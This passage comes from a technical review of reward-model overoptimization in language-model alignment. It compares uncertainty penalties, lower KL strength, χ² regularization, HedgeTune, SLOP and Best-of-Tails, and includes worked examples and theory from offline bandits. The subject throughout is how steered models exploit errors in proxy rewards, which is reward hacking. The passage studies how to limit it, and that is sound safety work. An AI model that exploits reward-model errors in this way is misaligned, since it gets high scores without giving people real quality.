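Choosing among several weights by their results brings back the optimizer's curse. If five weights were equally good and their measured accuracies had independent errors of one point, the highest measured accuracy would be 1.16 points too high on average. The overestimate is smaller here because every weight reranks the same candidate responses, so the errors are correlated. It can't explain Yu and colleagues' gain of almost ten points over the reward alone. But it could explain the 0.8 points by which the reward and penalty together beat the penalty alone on GSM8K, or the 0.4 points by which the variance penalty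 beat the mean for Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies.

### What the judge can miss

Coste et al. and Yang et al. each use a single gold model both to label the training data and to judge the results. As in Gao et al.'s experiments, this hides the gold model's own mistakes, because the proxies learn them from the labels, the steered model exploits them, and the final score counts this as an improvement.

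Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show that conservative methods can still produce factual errors. One prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The best-of-12,500 answers all name Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, but the one selected using the mean puts it 17.6 miles away, compared with 10.7 miles for the minimum and 23.7 miles for the variance penalty. After reinforcement learning, the distance is 43 miles with the minimum and 70 miles with the variance penalty. At most one of these distances can be right. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' results as strong, and the answers do avoid the endless repetition that a single proxy produced. But a gold model that gives high scores to fluent, specific answers would not necessarily penalize an invented number.

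## Does a lower inverse temperature do the same work?

An uncertainty penalty and a lower β both weaken the effect of high scores on the sampled distribution. A lower β needs only one reward model and no estimate of σ, so the penalty is worth its extra computation only if it changes the distribution in a way that no choice of β can.

### When the two coincide

Suppose that, for one prompt, uncertainty is a linear function of the estimated reward, so that σ(y) = a + cμ(y) for every response. Then

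μ(y) − λσ(y) = (1 − λc) μ(y) − λa.

If σ = a + cμ, the constant λa cancels when we normalize the tilt, so the penalized tilt at β is the point-estimate tilt at β(1 − λc). Conversely, if a tilt by μ − λσ at β equals a tilt by μ at some other value β′, then β(μ − λσ) and β′μ differ only by a constant, which makes σ linear in μ. So if σ is not linear in μ, no change in β makes the point-estimate tilt match the penalized one. Even in the linear case, c may vary by prompt, and then each prompt needs a different β.

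Shrinking equally noisy scores towards their average also only multiplies β by t²/(s² + t²), where s² is the variance of the noise and t² is the variance of the true rewards.

A penalty has no effect on best-of-n as long as μ − λσ rises whenever μ does. In the worked example with responses A to D, this holds for every λ below 1.33. Above 1.33, D's penalized score is lower than C's, so best-of-n picks C over D.

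The table shows the expected true reward in that example at several values of β. The reference model scores 0.50.

| β | Tilt by μ | Tilt by μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.504 | 0.53 |
| 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.47 | 0.94 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 1.81 |

Tilting by the point estimate works best at a β of about 0.08, where it barely improves on the reference model, and above about 0.16 it is worse than no steering. At β = 0.43, the unpenalized tilt has the same KL divergence (0.15 nats) as the penalized tilt at β = 1, but less than half the true reward. The penalty also makes stronger steering safe in this example, because C, the best response, has the highest penalized score.

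In practice σ is often partly linear in μ, because high scores tend to be the uncertain ones, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. To separate the two effects, a developer can fit a line σ ≈ a + cμ, weighting each response by its reference probability, and call the remainder e(y). The penalized tilt is then proportional to

p0(y) exp(β(1 − λc) μ(y)) × exp(−βλ e(y)).

The first exponential is an ordinary tilt at a lower β, and only the second can reorder responses. In the example c is 0.33, so the penalty with λ = 2 lowers β from 1 to 0.34. The lower β alone raises the expected true reward from −0.47 to 0.44, and the rest of the penalty raises it to 0.94. The lower β accounts for about two thirds of the gain, even in an example built to favor the penalty.

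### A Gaussian case

A model with Gaussian features shows what the remainder does. Suppose a vector of features φ describes each response, and φ has a standard normal distribution N(0, I) under the reference model. The reward is θᵀφ, and the posterior over the weights θ has mean m and covariance S. The estimated reward of a response is then mᵀφ and its variance is φᵀSφ. With the variance penalty (λ/2)φᵀSφ, the logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

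−½ φᵀφ + β mᵀφ − (βλ/2) φᵀSφ.

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with

mean β(I + βλS)⁻¹m and covariance (I + βλS)⁻¹.

Without the penalty, the mean response is βm, so changing β only rescales it. The penalty can change the mean's direction by shrinking its components in uncertain directions.

If the posterior is equally uncertain in every direction, S = s²I and the mean is βm/(1 + βλs²). This is a multiple of m, so a lower β without the penalty would give the same expected reward, whatever the true weights. The penalty also narrows the spread of responses by the factor 1/(1 + βλs²), which increases the KL divergence without changing the expected reward, so a lower β is better in this case.

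With two features, m = (1, 1) and S = diag(0, 1), the posterior has no uncertainty about the first weight but some about the second. At β = 4 and λ = 1, the average response has features (4, 0.8), and the KL divergence from the reference model is 8.7 nats, about the same as for best-of-16,000 sampling. An unpenalized tilt reaches the same divergence at β = 2.95. The table compares the expected rewards of the two tilts for three possible sets of true weights.

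| True weights | Penalized tilt, β = 4 | Unpenalized tilt, β = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the posterior mean | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| (1, −0.5) | 3.6 | 1.48 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1.2 | 1.48 |

The penalty more than doubles the reward when the error is in the second weight, where the posterior is uncertain. When the error is in the first weight, the penalty steers the model almost entirely by the feature with the wrong weight, and the result is worse than with no steering. A lower β gives the same result in both cases because it treats the two features alike.

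If the posterior is correct, the second weight is a draw from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The penalized tilt then scores higher only when that weight is below 0.49, which happens 30% of the time. On average it scores 1.1 points lower than the unpenalized tilt, but it protects against bad cases. At the 5th percentile of the second weight, −0.64, the penalized tilt scores 3.5 and the unpenalized one 1.0.

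### The KL term as a guard against wrong rewards

A lower β is itself a kind of pessimism. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved this for reinforcement learning in general in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. If an agent maximizes expected reward minus a convex penalty on its behavior, its best policy is also optimal, without the penalty, for a worst-case reward function that an imaginary opponent chooses. The opponent is penalized for moving the reward away from the original, and the form of the agent's penalty determines the size of the opponent's. If the agent has an entropy penalty, the opponent's penalty for lowering a reward grows exponentially with the size of the reduction.

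Other penalties therefore protect against different errors. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same duality to a new objective and cites a result showing that rewarding an agent for visiting varied states makes it more robust to spatially correlated changes in reward.

For the KL penalty, *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* gives the opponent's options exactly. The opponent may subtract Δ(y) from the reward of each response as long as

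E_p0[exp(βΔ(y))] ≤ 1.

The opponent's best attack on the reward tilt gives every response the same reward, (1/β) log Z, so the sampler gains nothing by changing its choice. In the worked example at β = 1, this common reward is 1.64, and the opponent reaches it by lowering D by 2.36 and C by 0.36, and raising B by 0.64 and A by 1.64. A smaller β loosens the constraint and lets the opponent make larger changes.

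Lowering β is therefore pessimism about every departure from the reference model, however strong the evidence for the reward. The opponent would lower D's reward by the same 2.36 points even if thousands of raters had confirmed that D deserved its 4.

The constraint also leaves out some errors that matter. It implies, by Jensen's inequality, that the opponent can't lower the average reward under the reference model. An estimate that is six points too high on D and right everywhere else violates the constraint at any positive β. To cover errors of every kind, we can add a term for the excess. If the reward model overestimates the true reward of y by Δ(y), the expected true reward of the tilt is at least

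(1/β) log E_p0[exp(β r(y))] − (1/β) log E_p0[exp(βΔ(y))].

The first term is the value of the trade-off between reward and divergence, and the second measures the errors. In the example, the bound at β = 1 is 1.64 − 3.05 = −1.41, and the actual value is −0.47. At β = 0.08, the bound is 0.84 − 0.38 = 0.46, and the actual value is 0.504. The bound is reassuring only when β is so low that the tilt has little effect on the samples.

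### HedgeTune

A developer who relies on β alone has to choose its value. The derivative of the expected true reward with respect to β equals the covariance, under the current tilt, between the true reward and the estimated reward. Raising β therefore helps as long as the steered model's responses with higher estimated rewards still tend to have higher true rewards. In the worked example, the covariance is 0.10 at β = 0 and reaches zero near β = 0.08.

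HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, finds this point from data. The developer collects responses with both proxy and gold scores, replaces each proxy score with its rank between 0 and 1, and solves for the strength at which the derivative is zero. For soft best-of-n, the condition is the zero covariance just described, with ranks in place of scores. For best-of-n, with r_t(u) as the average gold reward of responses at rank u, the condition is

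∫ r_t(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

The gold scores are needed once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every response.

They also introduce best-of-Poisson, a one-parameter sampler that draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses and returns the best. When ranks replace the rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exact tilt's at the same expected proxy reward.

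Their main theorem is that, as strength increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses ranked between 0.7 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of 0.20 at n = 1, 0.43 at n = 5, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. Best-of-n and the tilt do have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls with rank, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. If the pattern is more complicated, a root-finder may stop at the wrong turning point, so the developer should check the whole curve.

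Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two disagreed only in the top 5%, a tuned soft best-of-n achieved 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about n = 50. They then used Coste and colleagues' responses and gold scores, and trained their own 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. When a proxy led to overoptimization, tuning n or β recovered the peak gold score, but when a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was β = 0.

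HedgeTune therefore finds the best result that changing the strength can give, and a penalty is useful only if it beats that result. A fair test would tune β for the single reward model, and both β and λ for the penalized one, on the same gold scores. Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs come closest to this test, since a single proxy needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 while the penalized ensembles needed 0.01, but the ensembles also benefited from averaging.

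### Changing the divergence

A developer can also keep the single reward model and replace the KL divergence with something stricter about rare responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the χ² divergence, ½ E_p0[(q(y)/p0(y) − 1)²]. Maximizing E_q[r] minus 1/β times this divergence gives

p(y) = p0(y) max{β(r(y) − ν), 0},

where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor that multiplies the reference probability grows linearly with the reward, where the tilt's factor grows exponentially. Responses that score below ν drop out altogether.

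In the worked example at β = 1, ν is −0.2, and the new probabilities of A to D are 0.10, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.21. The expected true reward is 0.60, compared with −0.47 for the tilt at the same β. The best setting, β = 1.25, gives 0.625, which is higher than any tilt by the point estimate gives but well below the 0.94 from the penalized tilt. The χ² rule limits the effect of any high score, but D still gets the largest increase because the rule does not depend on σ.

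The reason for choosing χ² is an inequality about errors. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, the average error on the responses of a steered model q is at most

√(E_q[q(y)/p0(y)] × ε²).

The first factor equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, so limiting that divergence limits the harm from the errors. Limiting the KL divergence gives no comparable limit on the harm. Suppose one response in a million is worthless and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, which makes ε² only 0.0001. A steered model with a KL divergence of 1 nat can give that response a probability of 9.5%. Choosing at random from the best 37% of responses also has a KL divergence of 1 nat, and the average of q/p0 under q is then 2.72. If we limit that average to 2.72 instead of limiting the KL divergence, the bad response gets a probability of at most 0.13%.

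Huang and colleagues use this to explain why best-of-n deteriorates. Selecting from n responses multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, so the reward model's errors can add a loss of about √n × ε. A larger n also makes it more likely that a good response is among the candidates. Balancing these two effects gives a best n that grows like ε^(−2/3) and a loss of order ε^(2/3). Their method achieves a loss of order ε, which they prove is the best possible up to constants. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the loss is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for their method. They add that a KL-divergence tilt can fail to match their guarantee whatever the value of β.

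Their sampler first draws N responses and finds the ν that makes the average factor equal to one. It then draws up to N more, one at a time, and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor. If it accepts none, it returns one more fresh draw. The number of draws needed grows with β times the reward range, up to a logarithm, because the factor can't exceed one plus that product. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 1, the largest possible factor is 11, whereas for the exponential tilt it could be as high as 22,000.

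With β fixed, extra draws only bring the samples closer to the target distribution, so performance never drops below the guaranteed level as N grows. Huang and colleagues found this in experiments on GSM8K, while best-of-n first improved and then declined. Soft best-of-n with a fixed β is similarly stable because it converges to the tilt as n grows. The benefit of having separate parameters for steering strength and amount of computation therefore doesn't depend on χ².

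Yu and colleagues, whose novelty penalty lowers individual scores, say the χ² method is too conservative in practice. They argue that it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so blocks some that are better. They also say that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most of the models Huang and colleagues tried. The argument fits the worked example, and the criticism doesn't come from a rival group, since Adam Block co-wrote both papers. But Yu and colleagues' main experiments compare their penalty with the reward model alone, not with the χ² method, and their own score also penalizes responses for being unusual.

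### Tempering the reference model

Wang and colleagues add a second adjustable number, an exponent τ on the reference model:

p(y) ∝ p0(y)^τ exp(β r(y)).

Setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary tilt. A value above 1 gives more weight to the reference model's probabilities, which penalizes low-probability responses. Soft best-of-n draws candidates from the reference model and samples among them using the score (τ − 1) log p0(y) + β r(y). Unlike changing β, changing τ can reorder responses.

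They extend this to any number of models by taking a weighted sum of their scores, and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. The weights need not sum to one and can be negative, which lets the pool use a model that is reliably wrong. They use gradient ascent to find the weights that maximize the average gold reward on a calibration set. HedgeTune is essentially the special case with τ = 1 and one non-negative β.

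Their first test paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. They calibrated on 200 multiple-choice science questions and tested on the other 4,041. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time. When the proxy's accuracy was 40% or lower, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best non-negative β was 0, so the pool ignored the proxy. With negative weights allowed, the pool's accuracy rose again for the worst proxies, because it could avoid the answers they chose.

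The second test pooled four small language models on GSM8K and scored each solution by its average log probability per token under each model. Averaged over 20 to 200 candidates, choosing the solution with the highest SLOP score was 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest best-of-n baseline for three of the generating models, and 0.2 points less accurate for the fourth. The gains are modest, but the comparison is hard because the baseline was the best of several for each generating model.

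Signed weights need a calibration set with many prompts. Calibrating on only the worked example's prompt could give τ = −1 and β = −0.57, which reverses the rankings of both the reference model and the reward model. C then becomes the most likely response, and scaling up both weights brings the expected true reward as close to 2 as we like, but the rule would be useless for any other prompt.

SLOP doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, but its algorithm could include one. If σ(y) were added to the pool as another score, its weight would be −βλ, so calibrating the weights against the gold scores would set β and λ together. A weight near zero would mean that adjusting β alone works about as well as also penalizing uncertainty.

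### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on the tilt's true reward depends on E_p0[exp(βΔ)], which is infinite if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The bound then guarantees nothing for any positive β. If the estimated rewards have a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite and the tilt doesn't exist.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on the KL divergence gives no protection in this case. They raise the reference model's probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t) log(c/(t F(t))), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. This divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

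For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is t⁻³, and set c = 10. With t = 1,000, the steered model produces scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses. This raises the average score by 15 at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is still 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the responses are still ordinary, so if the high scores are errors, the true reward is no higher than the reference model's.

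Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that other distributions also have a high score and low divergence, so the result of training depends on the optimizer. A similar result holds without a KL term. If the errors have a heavy tail and are independent of the true reward, which has a lighter tail, then the expected true reward returns to the reference average as the minimum proxy score for accepting a response rises. If both tails are light, the errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

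Reward models seem to be in the lighter-tailed group. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. The evidence from 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They also used gradient methods to search for high-scoring sequences, and the best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.02 at a divergence of 13 nats. They could not search all possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors.

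Overoptimization happens anyway, and they attribute it to errors that depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, true rewards are standard normal. The proxy is exact for responses whose true reward is outside −1 to 1, and has Gaussian errors with variance 4 for the rest. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward of accepted responses approaches zero, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors.

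A penalty on σ is well suited to this example, since σ is 2 for the mediocre responses and 0 for the others. Without a penalty, mediocre responses make up more than half of those that score above 1. Subtracting 2σ raises that threshold to about 4, a score that roughly one response in ten thousand reaches. Above it, mediocre responses still dominate because their scores have a wider spread. A fixed penalty therefore helps at any practical n but does not change the limit.

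Ensembles behave in much the same way when errors have a heavy tail. Suppose five reward models have independent errors, each above t with probability t⁻³. Their minimum is above t with probability t⁻¹⁵. This helps best-of-n a great deal, because it would almost never sample a response with such a large minimum error. But t⁻¹⁵ is still a heavy tail, so the KL argument still applies. Raising the chance of a minimum above 1,000 to 1% takes 0.98 nats, compared with 0.15 for a single model. With a threshold of a million, a 0.001% chance adds the same amount to the mean and takes only 0.002 nats. If the five models share their errors, the minimum has the same tail as a single model.

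A penalty avoids the problem only if Δ − λσ has a light upper tail, so σ must grow with the error on the most extreme responses. A bounded uncertainty estimate can't do this. Limiting the χ² divergence works better than limiting KL, because the χ² bound needs only a finite mean squared error. With the t⁻³ tail, the mean squared error ε² is 3, and limiting the average of q/p0 under q to 2.72 keeps the average error below 2.9. A KL limit of 1 nat allows the average error to be arbitrarily large.

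The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this would rule out the catastrophe, but warn that it can distort the goal when true rewards are also heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits. For Bradley-Terry scores the distortion should be small, since a response that leads by 10 points already has a 99.995% predicted chance of winning. But a cap does not correct the error on response D in the worked example, because its score of 4 is well within the ordinary range.

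## What theory guarantees for a pessimistic tilt

Experiments show how a penalty works for particular reward models. Statisticians have studied more generally how much reward data a developer needs for a tilt to come close to the best possible one, and whether an uncertainty penalty reduces that amount.

### The offline problem

The usual setting is an offline contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, picks one option, and receives a reward for it. Here the context is the prompt and the options are the possible responses. "Offline" means that the learner cannot ask for more ratings and has only a fixed dataset of M responses drawn from the reference model, each with a noisy rating. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

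The goal is still the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so the best distribution, p*, is the tilt by the true reward r. The learner's distribution q falls short of p* on this trade-off by (1/β) KL(q‖p*), and the theorems bound this shortfall after M ratings. The theorems take β as given, so they don't show whether it was a sensible choice.

Most results for this setting come from a group at UCLA. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyze numerical ratings and then obtain similar rates for pairwise comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

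### Two kinds of coverage

We can estimate a response's reward from the data only if the reference model produces that response often enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, F, G and H, and β = 20.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Probability under p* | Ratio p*/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9975 | 2.0 |
| G | 0.4999 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| H | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000000009 | 0.00009 |

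Coverage of the optimal policy is the largest ratio in the last column, C_opt = 2.0. Coverage of every policy is the largest ratio that any distribution could reach, and a distribution that always returns H has a ratio of 10,000. A smaller ratio means better coverage, so the data cover the best tilt very well and some other distributions very badly.

These ratios treat every response as unrelated to the others, but a reward model generalizes. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use a measure that depends on the set of reward functions the learner considers possible:

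D²(y) = max over g, h of (g(y) − h(y))² / E_p0[(g − h)²].

D²(y) is large if two candidate reward functions can agree on the reference model's typical output but differ on y. Its maximum over all responses, D_all, measures coverage of every policy, and its average under p*, D_opt, measures coverage of the optimal policy. If the candidates include every possible reward function, D²(y) is 1/p0(y), so in the example D_all is 10,000 and D_opt is 2.0. If rewards are linear in a feature vector, D²(y) has the same form as the variance of a Bayesian linear head.

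Generalization can make D_opt much smaller than the ratio p*/p0. In one of Zhao and colleagues' constructions, two common responses each have one of two features, a rare response has both, and the reward is the sum of the features' values. If the rare response has probability 0.001 under p0 and β is set so that it has probability one half under p*, its ratio p*/p0 is 500. But D_opt is only about 3, because the values of both features can be learned from ratings of the two common responses.

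### Why a lower bound needs less coverage

The pessimistic algorithm first fits a reward function ḡ to the ratings by least squares. It then subtracts a bonus Γ(y), chosen to exceed the error |ḡ(y) − r(y)| on every response at once with probability 1 − δ. Finally, it tilts the reference model by ĝ = ḡ − Γ. Γ is called a bonus because online learning algorithms add the same quantity to encourage exploration. In Zhao and colleagues' version, Γ(y) is D(y) times a factor that shrinks roughly like 1/√M and grows with the size of the set of candidate reward functions, so ĝ is a lower confidence bound with D(y) as the uncertainty.

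The proof that this works starts with an inequality that holds for any estimate g. Its tilt has a shortfall of at most

β E_m[(r − g)²],

where m is the tilt by some weighted average of r and g. The error enters squared because p* is already the optimum, so small changes in the scores have no first-order effect. Since the average squared error of a least-squares fit falls like 1/M, so can the shortfall.

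The difficulty is that m could be any tilt between p* and the learner's own. Suppose H appears once in a dataset of 10,000 ratings, and its noisy rating is 1 instead of 0. Even if the estimates for F and G are exact, the plug-in tilt, which uses ḡ without a penalty, gives H a probability of 81%. The squared error on H is 1, and its average is negligible under p* but 0.81 under the plug-in tilt. The plug-in tilt's shortfall is 0.73, while the reference model's is 0.12. Without a penalty, a proof can rule this out only by assuming that the data cover every tilt the estimates might produce.

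With a valid lower bound, ĝ is never above r. Consider moving gradually from r to ĝ and tilting by the scores along the way. Every response's score falls, and the most underrated responses lose the most probability. The average squared error therefore shrinks along the path, and it is largest at the start, where the tilt is p*. In the algebra, the derivative of this average is β times the covariance between Δ and Δ², where Δ = ĝ − r. That covariance can't be positive when Δ is never positive. So m can be replaced by p*, and because the total underestimate is at most 2Γ, the shortfall is at most

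4β E_p*[Γ(y)²].

Only the uncertainty about responses that p* would actually use appears in this bound.

The example can use the simpler bonus for unrelated responses, √(4 log(2A/δ)/M_y), where A is the number of responses and M_y is the number of ratings of y. For δ = 5%, the bonus is 0.06 for F and G, which have 5,000 ratings each, and 4.4 for H. Subtracting it lowers H's score to −3.4, and the shortfall is practically zero.

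Overestimating H's reward by one point ruins the tilt, but underestimating it by one point has almost no effect, because p* puts little probability on H.

### How the error grows with β

Several groups have proved rates for the plug-in and pessimistic tilts. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. L is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate. The numerical column uses β = 20, M = 10,000 and L = 3, one for each unknown reward in the example.

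| Tilt | Bound on the shortfall | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, using coverage of every policy | β D_all L / M | 60 |
| Plug-in, no coverage condition | β e^β L / M | 2.9 million |
| Pessimistic | β D_opt L / M | 0.012 |

The reference model's own shortfall can't exceed 1, so the first two bounds are uninformative here. They leave open whether the plug-in tilt does badly, but in this example one unlucky rating is enough to make it fail.

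The second bound uses the fact that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no tilt can multiply a response's probability by more than e^β. The squared error under any tilt is therefore at most e^β times the squared error under the reference model, and the least-squares fit keeps the error under the reference model small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this bounded ratio to show that the plug-in tilt reaches an error of order 1/M without pessimism. It also reports experiments in which the plug-in tilt did about as well as more elaborate methods.

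The two approaches hardly differ at small β. In the example with β = 1, e^β is 2.72 and D_opt is 2.70. At β = 5, e^β is 148, and at β = 20 it is 485 million. A penalty is therefore justified mainly when steering is strong, or when the range of rewards is wide enough to make β times that range large.

Pessimism still needs some coverage. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method, including pessimistic ones, some problems require a number of ratings proportional to C_opt. In their simulations on small problems, the pessimistic algorithm's shortfall fell in proportion to 1/M, as predicted, and results were worse where coverage was worse.

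The rates above also grow in proportion to β, which can't continue forever, because the shortfall is bounded. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle what happens when responses are unrelated and there are S prompts with A responses each. The pessimistic tilt's shortfall is of order

β S A C_opt / M when β is below about √(M/(S A C_opt)), and √(S A C_opt / M) above it.

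In the example, the KL term's curvature keeps the error small up to β = 41. Beyond that, the KL term hardly matters, and the shortfall has the slower 1/√M rate of ordinary reward maximization. For strong steering, the proof extends the earlier argument for picking the option with the highest lower bound. It bounds the shortfall by E_p*[r − ĝ], which does not contain β, so with a valid penalty the guarantee stays the same however large β gets.

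Ji and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Their hardest cases for strong steering have many equally good responses. If 100 of 300 equally likely responses tie for best, ordinary reward maximization can return any one of them, which gives a ratio of 300. The best tilt spreads evenly over all 100, however large β is, so C_opt is only 3. The data cover p* well, but the learner still has to tell the 100 good responses from the 200 bad ones.

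These rates are of little direct use for language models, because A is the number of possible texts and almost no text has a rating. The relevant version uses a set of candidate reward functions. Its upper and lower bounds don't quite match, because one contains D_opt and the other C_opt.

### Other measures of change

Some training methods use the forward KL divergence, KL(p0‖q), which swaps the two distributions. It mainly punishes a steered model for dropping responses that the reference model gives. The best solution is

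p(y) = p0(y) / (β(ν − r(y))),

where the constant ν lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 20, this leaves G a probability of 7.6%, compared with 0.25% under the ordinary tilt.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that pessimism works here too. The shortfall is of order β C_opt² S A / M for unrelated responses, where the best earlier result had a 1/√M rate. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the average error need not shrink along the path from r to ĝ. They instead bound the shortfall by

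2β Σ p*(y)² / p0(y) × (r(y) − ĝ(y))²,

using an inequality that again requires ĝ to be at most r everywhere. The additional factor p*/p0 explains why C_opt appears squared, and they don't know whether the square is necessary. Their lower bound confirms the dependence on β, S, A and M when the reference model covers responses evenly.

Pessimism may be unnecessary for divergences that punish large ratios more strongly. The 2025 analysis by Zhao and colleagues covers divergences of the form E_p0[f(q/p0)] where f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never drops below some α > 0. The χ² divergence qualifies, with α = 1. The KL divergence does not, because f(x) = x log x has curvature 1/x, which vanishes at large ratios. For a strongly convex f, the plug-in solution has a shortfall of at most about

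(β/α) E_p0[(r − ḡ)²].

The average is under the reference model, which generates the data, so the guarantee needs no coverage condition. The resulting rate, β L / (α M), is the best possible.

When H gets the unlucky rating, the plug-in χ² solution gives it a probability of 0.12%, compared with 81% for the tilt. The χ² solution's shortfall is 0.0008, within the limit of 0.002, but that shortfall is now measured against the best χ²-regularized distribution. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the stronger regularization, which keeps both the learned and the best distribution close to the reference model. When good responses are very rare under the reference model, the best χ² solution may also give them little probability, and a small shortfall from it is then less valuable.

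### Selecting from a fixed number of candidates

The offline results describe exact tilts, but best-of-n returns one of n samples. Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about best-of-n with their novelty penalty. They model responses as vectors drawn independently from the reference model, with a true reward that is linear in those vectors. Under conditions on the reference model, the reward model and the two networks that measure novelty, the penalized choice beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log n). As n grows, the gap between its reward and the best candidate's becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's reward. Yu and colleagues call the assumptions "somewhat strong" and present the theorem as a proof of concept.

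An invented Gaussian example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose responses have two independent standard normal features, the true reward is the first feature, and the reward model scores (first + second)/√2. With 512 candidates, the best true reward averages 3.04, but best-of-n averages only 2.15 because the score gives the useless second feature as much weight as the first. Best-of-n gets the same 71% of the best true reward for any n, so the gap grows like √(log n). Subtracting λ times the square of the second feature from the score, for any λ > 0, limits how much that feature can add, while the first can keep rising with n, so the ratio approaches 100%.

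The result depends on which directions the penalty covers. If novelty instead measures distance from the average in both features, with λ = 0.25, the penalized score is highest where both features equal 1.41. The chosen response's true reward then approaches 1.41 as n grows, which is worse than ordinary best-of-n. So the theorem's conclusion cannot hold for a penalty that also grows without limit along the direction of true quality. This matters in practice because excellent responses are often unusual too.

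In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ask when a developer should be cautious at all. They bound the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and a reweighted reference model. The bound includes terms for coverage and for having only n samples, a distortion term, and the gain in proxy reward, which lowers the bound. The distortion term is the same χ² limit on the reward model's average error that Huang and colleagues use, with ε as the root-mean-square error under the reference model. Aggressive weights increase both the gain and the distortion.

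The possible gain depends on how the proxy scores are distributed. For scores between 0 and 1, Hsu and colleagues model the probability that a score lies within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), and they call the tail heavy when κ is large. For κ = 4, 56% of responses score above 0.9, while for κ = 0.25, only one in 10,000 does. This differs from the heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which concern unbounded scores. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the exponential tilt is better for light tails, because it can find rare high-scoring responses, and that more cautious linear weights, like those of the χ² method, are better for heavy tails.

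Hsu and colleagues' method estimates κ for each prompt from the candidates' scores and adjusts the weights accordingly. The weights have the form [1 + (a − 1)x]^(1/(a−1)), where x is the scaled score and a is adjustable. At x = 5, the weight is 6 when a = 2 and about 12 when a = 1.5. It approaches 148 as a approaches 1, where the formula becomes the exponential tilt. Hsu and colleagues report that the method outperformed fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across several combinations of models.

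The theoretical argument in *Best-of-Tails* is less secure than its experiments, because the bound doesn't always rank the rules as the paper concludes. At β = 10, ignoring the sampling term, the bound favors exponential over linear weights when ε is below about 0.37 for κ = 4, but only when ε is below about 0.07 for κ = 0.25. The threshold is higher in the heavy-tailed case (κ = 4) because high scores are common there, so a tilt can reach them with little distortion of the reference model. The ranking also depends on β, and an upper bound can't decide which rule is better. *Best-of-Tails* adapts to the distribution of scores, not to the uncertainty of any one score, so its results are not evidence for or against a penalty on σ.

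### A problem that the minimum cannot solve

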